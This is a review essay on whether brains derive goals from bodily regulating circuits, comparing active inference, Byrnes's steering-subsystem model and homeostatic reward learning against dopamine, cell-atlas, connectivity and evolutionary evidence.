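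*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which defends Edmund Rolls's theory of emotion, says the emphasis on interoception conflicts with the evidence on the James–Lange theory. For Rolls, an emotion is a state produced by a reward or punishment, and it gives the animal a goal. Food and pain would still matter in this theory, but an animal wouldn't have to sense its racing heart to be afraid.

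### Why not stay in a dark room?

If brains act to minimize surprise, we might expect an animal to find a dark, silent room and never leave. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) separates this "dark-room problem" into three objections.

The simplest objection is that an animal that minimizes surprise should avoid all stimulation, for instance by staying in a dark room. The standard answer is that surprise depends on what the animal expects. If it expects normal blood sugar, staying in a dark room without food becomes more surprising over time. Kulveit accepts that an active-inference system without fixed priors would by default just explore a bit and make its surroundings more predictable. Fixed priors, such as the expectation of normal blood sugar, give it an interest in food.

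Another objection is that animals also play and explore, and people value things they consider unlikely. Expected free energy can explain some curiosity, because it gives an agent a reason to seek clear information. It can also assign a high preference to an unlikely outcome, but only by separating what the agent prefers from what it expects. The theory then seems to express desires as probabilities rather than replace them.

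Sims's third objection is that the theory may be trivial, because theorists could explain anything an animal does by adding a new prior for it. Kulveit's hypothesis is less vulnerable to this objection because it specifies where the priors come from. They should correspond to variables that old circuits already regulated, and physiologists can identify many of those without first watching what the animal chooses. The objection would apply fully if the hypothesis needed a special fixed prior for friendship to explain why people have friends.

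### Pendulums and people

Friston's *free energy principle* extends well beyond the temperature example, describing anything that keeps its form over time as minimizing surprise. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that this misses what is special about living things. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, but it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing. An organism falls apart unless it keeps finding energy to rebuild the structures that let it find energy. Nave argues that only a system of this kind can have its own existence as a goal. Organisms also change in ways that nobody can list in advance, so no fixed set of equations could capture everything they might do.

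Kulveit's hypothesis can be true even if most of this criticism is right. It requires only some bodily variables with targets stable enough to guide learning, not a definition of life or equations that hold from birth to death. The targets can even change, as when a fever raises the temperature that the body maintains. Nave's argument does count against using the formula to explain why anything matters to an animal, since the same formula would describe an electric heater.

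### Does a thermostat predict anything?

Heaters are also central to Steven Byrnes's criticism in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Byrnes agrees that the cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, but objects to using the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuits that regulate heart rate. Byrnes calls the principle a tautology, because it follows from what it means to stay intact, and doubts that something equally true of bacteria is a good starting point for understanding human brains.

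In a simple thermostat, a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. Someone could say the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if the coil were sticky, or if two thermostats both had to switch on before the heater started. These questions are easy to answer if you think of the thermostat as a feedback system, but Byrnes bets they are very hard if you think of it as a predictor.

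The mathematics does cover thermostats. Engineers often use PID control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. *Predictive Coding* (2021) reports a proof that PID control is a special case of predictive coding with a very simple model. *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) applies active inference to robots and shows that its controller becomes an ordinary PI controller, which has no rate-of-change term, when the target fully determines the belief. In the temperature example, that happens when πₚ is so large that the estimate stays at 37 whatever the sensor reads.

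But this supports Byrnes's view of the word "prediction". Byrnes defines a prediction as a signal produced now and optimized to approximate a different signal that will occur later. A weather computer produces such signals. A value that stays at 37°C regardless of what happens doesn't qualify, and "set point" describes it better. Unlike a thermostat, the brain also learns to forecast that going out without a sweater will lead to a lower temperature. The hypothesis needs both the forecast and the set point, and calling them both predictions obscures their different roles.

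### One equation, two procedures

Byrnes's other main complaint is that fitting beliefs to the world and fitting the world to beliefs require different algorithms. When someone wrongly predicts what they will see, they then see the right answer, but when their action fails, they don't learn which action would have worked. Byrnes concludes that perception can use supervised learning, which learns from correct answers, while action requires reinforcement learning. Filan raised a similar worry in the interview, saying that someone who predicts they will see a cup in front of them shouldn't be able to satisfy that prediction by looking at a picture of one.

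The formula supports Byrnes's distinction between perception and action. To improve its estimate, the brain needs only the reading, the prior and the two precisions, all of which it already has. To choose an action, it also has to know how the action will change the reading. Buckley and colleagues gave their agent this knowledge in advance. A genome could do the same for shivering, but a person has to learn that putting on a sweater warms the body. Reinforcement learning is one way to use that knowledge, but a brain could also learn the consequences of actions by ordinary prediction and then search for a plan with a good outcome. That search would still be a different procedure from perception, even if one equation described both.

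Roman Leventov, who wrote *Predictive Minds* with Kulveit and von Stengel, responded in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Leventov agreed that perception and action almost always have separate machinery, but argued that researchers should also study the combined system because perception exists to guide action. Leventov thinks control theory works well for machines that engineers design, but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. A general theory could be especially useful for AI systems whose design nobody knows yet.

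Byrnes had challenged supporters of the free energy principle to name one concrete claim about the brain that is easier to discuss with the principle than without it. One commenter objected that the same complaints would rule out Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of physics that is also nearly a tautology. Byrnes answered that physicists can't avoid Hamiltonian mechanics when they solve practical problems. Leventov offered DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish appeared to learn within five minutes of playing the video game Pong. The researchers used active inference to help design the experiment, but Leventov accepted that it should be possible to explain the result in other terms, so the example doesn't really meet the challenge.

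Leventov also conceded that the free energy principle doesn't explain where an agent's preferences come from, so active inference has to take them as given. Kulveit's old regulating circuits could supply them, but those circuits could also guide learning through reward. Byrnes imagined a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold because its brain rewards it for warming up. Leventov replied that this is as much an assumption as saying the lizard predicts a constant temperature, and that scientists have to find out which algorithm better predicts its behavior.

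## Could reward signals do the same work?

A lizard can find warming up rewarding only if something in its brain detects the change in temperature and turns it into a teaching signal. Byrnes gives this job to the *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of the online series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem makes up less than a tenth of the brain's volume. The rest, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, is the *learning subsystem*.

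In Byrnes's view, the learning subsystem starts from scratch, with random outputs that may only make a newborn animal twitch. Squirrels and people may have similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but they learn different things because their steering subsystems reward different things, perhaps burying nuts for squirrels and gaining status for people.

Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. He rejects the discredited theory that evolution stacked a clever new brain on top of a reptilian one, though his account sounds similar. Even fruit flies seem to have counterparts to the two subsystems. If both are that old, evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to add signals that serve only to teach. It didn't have to rely on signals that already regulated the body, whereas in Kulveit's hypothesis it did.

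### Two sets of senses

A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands above it the way an approaching bird does. The genome can't encode where the visual cortex will represent birds, which is why, according to Byrnes, the brainstem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus. Genes can connect a detector there directly to the circuit for running away. Taste signals also go to both the cortex and the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem.

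Innate detectors like these can't recognise debt or soy sauce. Byrnes proposes that *thought assessors*, learned circuits mainly in the striatum and amygdala, link such concepts to steering signals. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each using whatever is active in the cortex to predict one signal, such as the signal to salivate or to release the stress hormone cortisol. Like the pain predictor in the wasp example, they use supervised learning, with the actual signal arriving a fraction of a second after each prediction.

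One especially large assessor predicts *valence*, Byrnes's term for how good or bad a thought is overall. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and tries another. The steering subsystem sets the actual valence using the assessors' outputs and its own senses, so it never has to interpret the thought.

### From a first bite to a plan

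Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before tasting it, a person can have a good concept of the cake and may even believe it will be delicious. But their assessors have not yet been trained on it, so they predict only a mild reaction.

With the first bite, the taste reaches the medulla as well as the cortex. Innate circuits respond with salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and a strongly positive valence. The reaction is bigger than the assessors predicted, so the steering subsystem sends them correction signals. The assessors then strengthen their connections from the neurons that were active at the time, including those that represent eating this cake. Afterwards, just thinking about eating the cake produces some positive valence.

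The plan comes from differences in valence between thoughts. An idle thought of cake gets a little valence, and a workable plan to buy some gets more, because workable plans have more often led to good things in the past. The brain keeps the thoughts with higher valence, so the person moves from daydreaming to phoning the bakery.

Standard algorithms for learning from reward would be far too slow at learning to plan ahead, because they pass value back only one time step per experience. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need to take about ten million holidays before they could plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that some concepts stay active for a long time. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and during the first bite of the sandwich, so one lunch may be enough to connect the bus ride with eating.

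The weak point is explaining how an assessor distinguishes a plan from a fantasy. One reader objected that vividly imagining cake probably activates the concept of cake more strongly than looking for a cash machine on a map, though the map is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote this part of the series in January 2026 and now says only that the cortex must contain some signal that separates the two, since people can tell them apart. Active inference has less trouble here because it scores a plan by its probable outcomes, and getting cake is not a probable outcome of daydreaming about it.

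### How much is a meal worth?

The reward for eating also has to depend on hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the reduction in the body's distance from its set points:

reward = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

In a simplified version with one bodily variable, *D* can be the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 2 units:

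| Energy before | Energy after | *D* before | *D* after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to a full one. The reward also depends on the size of the meal. At level 6, a meal worth 4 units gives a reward of 16, but a meal worth 8 gives no reward because it takes the animal as far above the set point as it was below. Earlier models multiplied the size of the meal by the degree of hunger, so for a hungry animal a bigger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing this difference experimentally.

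Their full formula covers several needs at once. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances of two variables from their set points, one version of it is

*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴)

With only one need, this still equals the squared distance. But if the animal at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the meal's reward drops from 12 to about 6.1. This fits experiments in which one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying others, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

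An animal would gain nothing by starving itself first, because falling from 10 to 6 gives a reward of −16 and returning to 10 gives 16. If later rewards counted for less, it would lose. For example, if each step's reward were worth 0.9 times the one before, the total would be −16 + 0.9 × 16, or −1.6.

Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. If γ is the discount per step, adding up the rewards gives

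total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The starting distance *D*₀ is fixed, so an animal can increase its reward only by reducing the later distances. An animal that maximizes discounted reward therefore keeps its body as close to the set points as it can. Without discounting, only the first and last distances would count, so a long famine would be no worse than a short one.

This also gives an animal a reason to act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this in a simulation, where the agent learned to warm itself at the cue because doing so reduced the later penalty.

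The formula is close to active inference. Keramati and Gutkin point out that *D* equals "surprise" if the probability of finding the body in a given state is proportional to *e*⁻ᴰ. If *D* is the squared distance from the set point, this probability forms a bell curve around it, like the preferred temperature in the winter walk example. The two theories should then favour the same option in a simple choice between two certain outcomes. But the free-energy account doesn't need reward to explain how the brain makes that choice, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's model the body stays stable only because the brain computes a reward and learns from it.

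### Water that doesn't count

An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss complicates the idea that reward comes from the body's actual recovery. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. Only the animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key. Yet water in the stomach satisfied thirst, since animals stopped after the same total amount either way.

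Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain calculates reward from an estimate based on taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. To model overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food. If the bonus is 5, the meal at level 10 gives a reward of 1 instead of −4, and the animal keeps eating even though it is full.

The experiment also poses a problem for Kulveit's view. A brain that learns by predicting its bodily state should, in principle, have been able to connect the yellow key with relief from thirst. Perhaps the relief came too slowly for the animals to make the connection. If so, bodily signals alone aren't enough for the genome to steer behavior, even for thirst, and it also needs faster signals from the mouth.

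### Two ways to fetch a sweater

Byrnes and Kulveit each give an example of someone who feels cold and fetches a sweater. Both think the cortex learns to predict the senses, so in either account the person knows that the sweater will be warm.

For Kulveit, that knowledge and a fixed expectation of normal body temperature are enough to send the person upstairs. In Byrnes's version, the person goes because an assessor has learned to predict positive valence from the thought of putting the sweater on. The person feels no warmth during the thirty seconds on the stairs, so the steering subsystem provisionally uses the assessor's prediction as the actual valence. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch set the valence, and the assessor learns from any difference between that and its prediction.

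An error in predicting a bodily signal shows which variable was mispredicted, in which direction and by how much, as when someone expects to be warm and is chilly. An error in valence shows only that things went better or worse than expected. If they went better, the cause could be a warm sweater or good news on the phone. Byrnes's other assessors supply some of the missing information, since each has its own error.

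Kulveit and Byrnes also differ on where the goal is. Kulveit puts it inside the predictive model, as a fixed prior. Byrnes puts it in the innate circuits of the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem has only estimates of what those circuits will favour, and these can be out of date. Someone who moves to the tropics may keep liking the thought of a thick sweater until they have been too hot in it a few times.

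The answer to Turner is nevertheless the same on both accounts, because both tie learned concepts to signals at locations the genome can specify. Kulveit even suggested imagining a blurrier line between sensory and reward signals. Hunger could well be both kinds of signal, as a feeling the cortex learns to predict and as a state that makes food more rewarding.

### When the body's needs change suddenly

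Suppose a hungry rat learned to press a lever for sugar water and is now thirsty. If it plans by predicting the state of its body, it should want the sugar water at once, but if it has stored only how good the lever used to be, it needs new experience first.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) discusses a test of this by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later made the rats thirsty and disconnected both the lever and the chain, so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from the results. These rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty clearly preferred the lever. Rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

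Yet in experiments on salt appetite, rats responded to a new need for salt without any such experience. Byrnes explains both results by how far ahead the assessors can predict. Specific predictions, such as "salt in the mouth soon", fade within seconds, while predictions of general valence extend much further ahead. When salt is imminent, the steering subsystem gets a specific prediction and can combine it with the body's current state. A rat at the lever still has to walk to the drinking place and open a flap, so only the old valence is available.

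The rats' behavior with the flap provides some support. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this difference, but a later experiment confirmed that experience mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

This counts against the idea that rats choose all their actions by predicting the state of their bodies. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of Kulveit's hypothesis, because the rats may never have learned that this liquid relieves thirst. People may also plan differently from rats. Byrnes thinks that specific predictions play at least some part in human long-term planning, and that this is why ordering a cake for next week is unpleasant when you feel sick.

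Reward learning can also adapt to new needs if it keeps separate accounts. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a value for each type of reward and weights it by the current need:

value = (hunger × food value) + (thirst × water value)

Suppose a path to the left has a food value of 5 and a water value of 1, while a path to the right has 1 and 4. An animal that learned only the totals, 6 and 5, would keep going left however thirsty it was. An animal that learned the values separately would turn right immediately when it was thirsty and its hunger was zero, without planning or new experience. This model is attractive because fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. But in its basic form it predicts that Dickinson and Balleine's thirsty rats would have gone to the lever immediately, since they should already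 have learned its water value.

### What dopamine neurons do in a hungry animal

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when an animal gets an unexpected reward or a cue that predicts a reward. The standard theory is that the bursts signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expected. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, these responses should change with the body's needs.

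Dopamine responses to food and water cues depend on what the animal currently needs. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. In hungry mice, the peak dopamine response was 7.6 standard deviations for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone. In thirsty mice, it was 4.4 for food and 8.4 for water. The researchers also stimulated AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that promote hunger, in mice that had eaten as much as they liked. The average response of the dopamine neurons that reacted to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water tone didn't change significantly.

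Most of the dopamine neurons responded to both tones, 72% in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of *Reward Bases*, in which each dopamine neuron handles one type of reward. Millidge and colleagues had found some neurons that favoured food and others that favoured juice, but they had data from only 19 neurons in one monkey. They also describe a version in which neurons handle mixtures of reward types, which the new recordings don't rule out.

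Hunger seems to work by making dopamine neurons easier to excite. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that stimulating AgRP neurons alone didn't raise average dopamine levels. It roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine neurons, and dopamine then rose more when food appeared. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest on the first encounter and much larger on a later one, as expected if the sight of a food acquires value through eating it.

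The dopamine also affected how much the mice ate. Suppressing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared made the mice eat less over the following half hour. Suppressing them only while the mice approached the food also reduced eating, though the mice approached it just as often.

How quickly the signal adapts is less clear. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), eight rats filled up on either food pellets or sugar solution and were then offered both. On the first trials, dopamine responses to the cues were lower than usual by about the same amount for both options. The rats needed some experience in the new state before the cue responses fully distinguished the two. But while the rats were responding and waiting for the reward, before they had tasted either option again, dopamine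 was already lower for the one they had filled up on. When they were next hungry, the old responses returned at once.

These recordings show that hunger changes the reward signal, so old regulating circuits probably don't influence learning only by producing sensations for the cortex to predict. But the recordings don't show that reward signals alone explain how these circuits influence learning. Active inference theorists often interpret dopamine as a signal of precision, and hunger could increase the precision of food-related predictions. The effect might even begin in the cortex, since Mamaligas and colleagues point out that hunger changes how a visual area there responds to food cues.

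A better test would separate learning about the body from learning about reward. Researchers could block a comfortable animal's dopamine signals while it learns that one chamber warms its skin. They would then restore the signals and cool the animal. If it goes straight to the warm chamber, predicting bodily signals was enough to give the place its value. Reward was essential if the animal has to warm up there again before it seeks the chamber out. Researchers could also disable the parts of the cortex that represent the body's state, leaving the hypothalamus and brainstem intact. Byrnes's account predicts that the animal would still learn to want a new food, because the circuits that reward eating receive taste and hunger signals independently of those cortical areas. On Kulveit's account, the animal should have trouble forming the new want.

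## Is the brain built the way the hypothesis needs?

Kulveit and Byrnes both assume that the genome specifies some parts of the brain in detail and leaves others largely to learning. A difference that big should be visible in the variety of cells. Researchers who surveyed the whole mouse brain found the greatest variety of neurons outside the cortex. Neuroscientists had expected great variety within the cortex, and one estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types.

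### Counting cell types

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in about four million mouse brain cells and grouped cells with similar gene activity into 5,322 clusters. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and closely related structures, such as the hippocampus, had only a moderate number, although they take up 4 to 15 times as much space as other major parts of the mouse brain.

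A separate survey of 4.4 million cell nuclei gave a similar result. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) identified 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neurons. The midbrain was the most varied region, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

Two members of that team, Chen and Macosko (2026), later proposed an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They argue that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus gain capacity by adding copies of the same units. The cortex of human ancestors, for example, grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, because the cells that produce neurons multiplied more. The hypothalamus and brainstem instead add new types of cell, because each reflex or drive needs its own circuit. Even the circuit for swallowing has to work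 dozens of muscles in the right order and keep track of breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

Chen and Macosko describe both patterns with a power law:

number of cell types = *a* × (number of neurons)ᵇ

The exponent *b* is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the hypothalamus and brainstem. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if *b* were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if *b* were 1.2.

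These counts are good evidence that the genome specifies a lot of detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but they don't show what the detail is for. The retina also has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, and it serves vision rather than hunger or fear. A low count doesn't prove that a region starts out blank, because genes could connect the same few types differently in different places.

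The numbers also depend on what counts as a type. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. Clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem are more alike than those in the cortex, so a stricter definition would probably merge more of them. But the procedure also destroyed many large neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain, so the counts there could be too low.

The contrast is less clear at a smaller scale. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in single areas of the cortex than in many of the small structures of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Much of the variety in those regions therefore comes from having many small structures with different cells. Langlieb and colleagues counted the cell types needed to account for 95% of the cells they had located in each small structure, and the midbrain had the highest average.

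Chen and Macosko call the hypothalamus and brainstem the brain's reward function, but this isn't independent support for Byrnes, because they took the idea of the two subsystems from him and he helped them write the paper. The cell counts don't depend on his theory. Maria Antonietta Tosches, a neuroscientist who wrote a commentary on the atlases, also concluded that "different rules govern neuronal diversity across the brain", according to Scientific American's *First Atlas of Every Mouse Brain Cell Could Improve Neuro Disease Treatments*. In any case, a hypothalamus with hundreds of cell types could influence the cortex through rewards, bodily sensations or both.

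### Are the regulating circuits connected to the cortex?

Kulveit's hypothesis also requires the regulating circuits to be connected to the parts of the brain that learn. Anatomists have mapped such connections in monkeys and other mammals by injecting substances that travel along nerve fibres. They found that the *limbic cortex*, a ring of cortex around the thalamus and hypothalamus, sends fibres directly to the hypothalamus and to brainstem structures that regulate the organs, hormones and immune system (reviewed in Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues, 2022, *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*).

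Researchers can't inject tracers into the brains of healthy volunteers, so they look for regions whose activity rises and falls together. *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with 90 people aged 18 to 40, who rested in a scanner for three ten-minute sessions. The scanner's magnetic field was 7 tesla, compared with 3 tesla in the group's earlier study of almost 700 people. The stronger field showed details about a millimetre across, which matters in the brainstem, where many structures are tiny.

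The team chose 7 regions in the cortex and 14 deeper ones. To find links that didn't depend on a few unusual participants, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with a random 72 of the 90 people, and mapped the links that appeared in more than 950 repetitions. Their results matched all the connections within the cortex known from animal tracing, and 96% of those involving deeper regions.

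Three of the five listed exceptions are between the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and another is between a midbrain region and the part of the insula that receives signals from the body. These are some of the links that matter most to the hypothesis. Still, the exceptions are more likely due to noisy signals from small structures than to missing fibres, since the fibres exist in other mammals.

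The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scans showed dense links among the 21 regions, including some between regions with no known direct connection. A method that finds this many links would confirm almost any list of expected ones. As a check, Zhang and colleagues tested a part of the parietal cortex that isn't known to control the organs. It had consistent links with only four of the regions, which suggests the system is distinct. But they used a lenient threshold for individual links, didn't correct for the number of links tested, and didn't compare the links with a direct measure of interoception, such as the brain's response to each heartbeat.

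The cortical regions belonged mainly to two known networks. One of them, the *default mode network*, is active when people remember the past, imagine the future or think about other people. This is encouraging for Kulveit because it suggests that the regions people use for planning are closely connected to those that regulate the body. However, the midbrain regions that contain dopamine neurons also had strong links with every cortical region in the study. Byrnes's reward signals would therefore have a route to the cortex too, and correlated activity can't show which signals travel along either route.

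### Does the cortex predict the body it controls?

Barrett and Simmons proposed in 2015 that limbic cortex both controls the organs and predicts how the results will feel. Their argument starts from the fact that most of the cortex has six layers, but limbic areas have no well-defined fourth layer. Elsewhere, that layer receives much of the sensory input that comes through the thalamus.

In macaques, fibres from less layered areas tend to start in the deep layers and end in the upper layers of more layered areas. Fibres running the other way start in the upper layers and end in the deep ones. Barrett and Simmons suggest that the fibres from less layered areas carry predictions and that the returning fibres carry errors.

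Suppose someone is about to run for a bus. According to the model:

1. Limbic cortex estimates from past experience that the muscles will need more blood, and it sends commands through the hypothalamus and brainstem to speed up the heart.
2. It also sends the middle and back of the insula a prediction of the signals that a faster heartbeat will produce.
3. The actual signals reach the insula through the brainstem and thalamus, and the insula sends back any difference.
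4. Limbic cortex changes its commands or its predictions, or the brain gives the incoming signals less weight.

The model also implies that predictions in limbic cortex should change slowly and be more stable than the body itself, because limbic cortex has few of the upper-layer neurons that process errors. These predictions are the closest thing in the anatomy to Kulveit's fixed priors, but they can still change. Barrett and Simmons say that they come from past experience, so the fixed target would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the hypothalamus.

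If the learning cortex helps to control the body, it can also alter the signals that are supposed to keep the cortex tied to the body's needs. Barrett and Simmons suggest that this happens in depression. A brain that keeps predicting stress keeps preparing the body for it, which can keep the stress hormone cortisol too high for a long time. The learned prediction would then be moving the body away from a healthy state.

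The evidence for such predictions was still mostly indirect in 2026. Barrett and Simmons cite an experiment in which the middle of the insula responded less to pictures of food when people's blood glucose was higher, while the response at the front didn't change. This fits the idea that the front of the insula issues predictions that are slow to reflect the body's current state, but a region unrelated to blood glucose would also have shown no change.

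Finding the separate prediction and error signals that Seth and Friston proposed looking for would be better evidence. Resting scans can't identify these signals, and a resolution of one millimetre is too coarse to separate the layers of the cortex cleanly.

In *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain* (2026), Barrett and Miller report that layering predicts the direction of most signals in the cortex, though they acknowledge that researchers still debate how far to trust such models. They also place the area that first receives bodily signals at or near the limbic end of the cortex, which blurs the 2015 model's contrast between an area that predicts and one that computes errors. They add that the brain compresses bodily signals heavily before they reach this area, so the cortex may have to learn from a rough summary of the body's state.

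### Did the old brain come first?

Kulveit says that evolution developed regulating circuits and then connected the cortex to them. This sounds like Paul MacLean's "triune brain", the discredited theory that evolution stacked newer brain layers on older ones, which Byrnes rejects. Similar accounts are still common. Scientific American calls the cortex "evolutionarily younger", and Yao and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem are older and have changed little. Katsumi and colleagues describe a cluster of neurons above the spinal cord to which evolution added brainstem structures and, eventually, the forebrain.

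These accounts are wrong for vertebrates. Chen and Macosko, like Byrnes, trace both parts back to the common ancestor of all vertebrates, which had a hypothalamus and a *pallium*, the part of the brain that became the cortex in mammals. The older parts also kept evolving. Chen and Macosko cite evidence that even the midbrain has gained new cell types fairly recently, which conflicts with the suggestion that it has hardly changed. Katsumi and colleagues could still be right about the animals that came before vertebrates.

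Kulveit's starting point still holds despite this correction, since regulation is older than brains. But there was probably never a vertebrate that had a fully formed hypothalamus and nothing resembling a cortex to connect it to.

The mechanism needs regulating circuits that the genome specifies, but those circuits don't have to be older than the cortex.

Age matters more to Kulveit's claim that the old circuits already covered most of what evolution "wanted". If both parts evolved together, evolution could have added new drives later, such as a desire for company in species that began to live in groups. Concern for a sick nephew then wouldn't have to develop from drives like hunger and temperature regulation. But these later drives could work through Byrnes's teaching signals rather than through the body.

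Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, in *The evolution of brain architectures for predictive coding and Active Inference*, suggest how simple regulating loops could have developed into complex brains. Their simplest loop holds body temperature near a fixed value. If it gains a connection to the eyes, an animal in a hot place can widen its blood vessels at sunrise, before it overheats. Evolution can also copy a loop for another purpose, such as escape. It can place slower loops above faster ones, or add a representation of the past and future so the animal can plan. The order of these changes doesn't affect the final design, which is another reason the hypothesis doesn't need a strict sequence of old and new.

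One example is an experiment with zebrafish in virtual reality. To avoid an electric shock, a fish had to swim to a red area when its surroundings turned blue, and stay put when they turned red. Researchers found neurons in the forebrain that represented the rule that red was safe. In a third of the fish, other forebrain neurons signalled an error when the scenery didn't move backwards as expected during swimming, and these fish were better at avoiding shocks. When the researchers stopped the scenery from responding, the fish kept beating their tails, as if they were still trying to correct the error.

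Zebrafish have no six-layered cortex, so acting on prediction errors doesn't seem to require one. But these errors were about what the fish saw rather than the state of its body, and the fish could have learned the rule about red through punishment. The wider evolutionary account is also a proposal. Pezzulo and colleagues show that each step would be useful and compare the resulting designs with living animals, but this can't establish that evolution took this route.

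### How much of the cortex is learned?

Turner's argument was strongest for a cortex that starts with random connections. Byrnes defended a similar view in an earlier post, *My computational framework for the brain*. People can learn about the parts of a rocket engine, which evolution can't have prepared them for, so Byrnes suggested that the cortex might learn everything this way. Byrnes also favoured a theory in which the cortex recodes its inputs almost at random, which would seem to rule out built-in knowledge. Chen and Macosko add that areas for vision, mathematics and language have very similar cells, and conclude that their different functions come mostly from their inputs and experience.

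The cortex is less uniform than this suggests. Barrett and Miller describe a gradient from the areas that first receive sight, sound and touch to limbic cortex. The main output neurons become larger, fewer and more densely connected toward limbic cortex, and the layers become less distinct. Activity also changes more slowly, going from milliseconds in sensory areas to seconds or minutes in limbic ones. The gradient appears in macaques and other mammals, so it is unlikely to result from what each animal learns.

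The genome probably also determines much of the long-distance wiring, so a baby doesn't have to discover which part of its cortex can reach the circuits that control its heart. The scans of people blind from birth showed that the areas that respond when someone thinks about other people's thoughts tend to be in the usual places even in them.

None of this means that babies are born with concepts. Engineers choose the layers of an artificial neural network before training it, and the network can still start with random connection strengths. Chen and Macosko make a similar comparison, treating the differences between cortical areas as settings that help each area learn a particular kind of input. But the rocket engine argument doesn't prove that the cortex starts out blank, because people could learn about engines from scratch and still have a head start with faces or speech.

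Kulveit's hypothesis is compatible with the cortex having some inborn structure. It requires only that people learn concepts such as "sweater", which is hardly in doubt, and that signals from the body reach a predictable part of the cortex, which the anatomy supports. However, the more structure the genome gives the cortex, the less is left for bodily signals to explain. For example, if babies are born with a bias towards faces and voices, that bias could account for some of the interest in other people that the hypothesis attributes to bodily signals.

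## What happens when bodily signals are altered or cut off?

A map of the fibres that connect the circuits regulating the body to the cortex can't show what an animal would do differently without the signals they carry. To find out, researchers have switched bodily signals on and off in rats and mice, and have studied people who lost some of them through illness or injury. These studies test the first four claims of the hypothesis, but they can't test the fifth, that AI designers could copy the arrangement.

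### Hunger neurons respond to the sight of food

AgRP neurons, the hunger-promoting cells in the hypothalamus, seem a good example of an old regulating circuit. Physiologists used to think these neurons slowly tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by giving the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active and recording the glow through an optical fibre.

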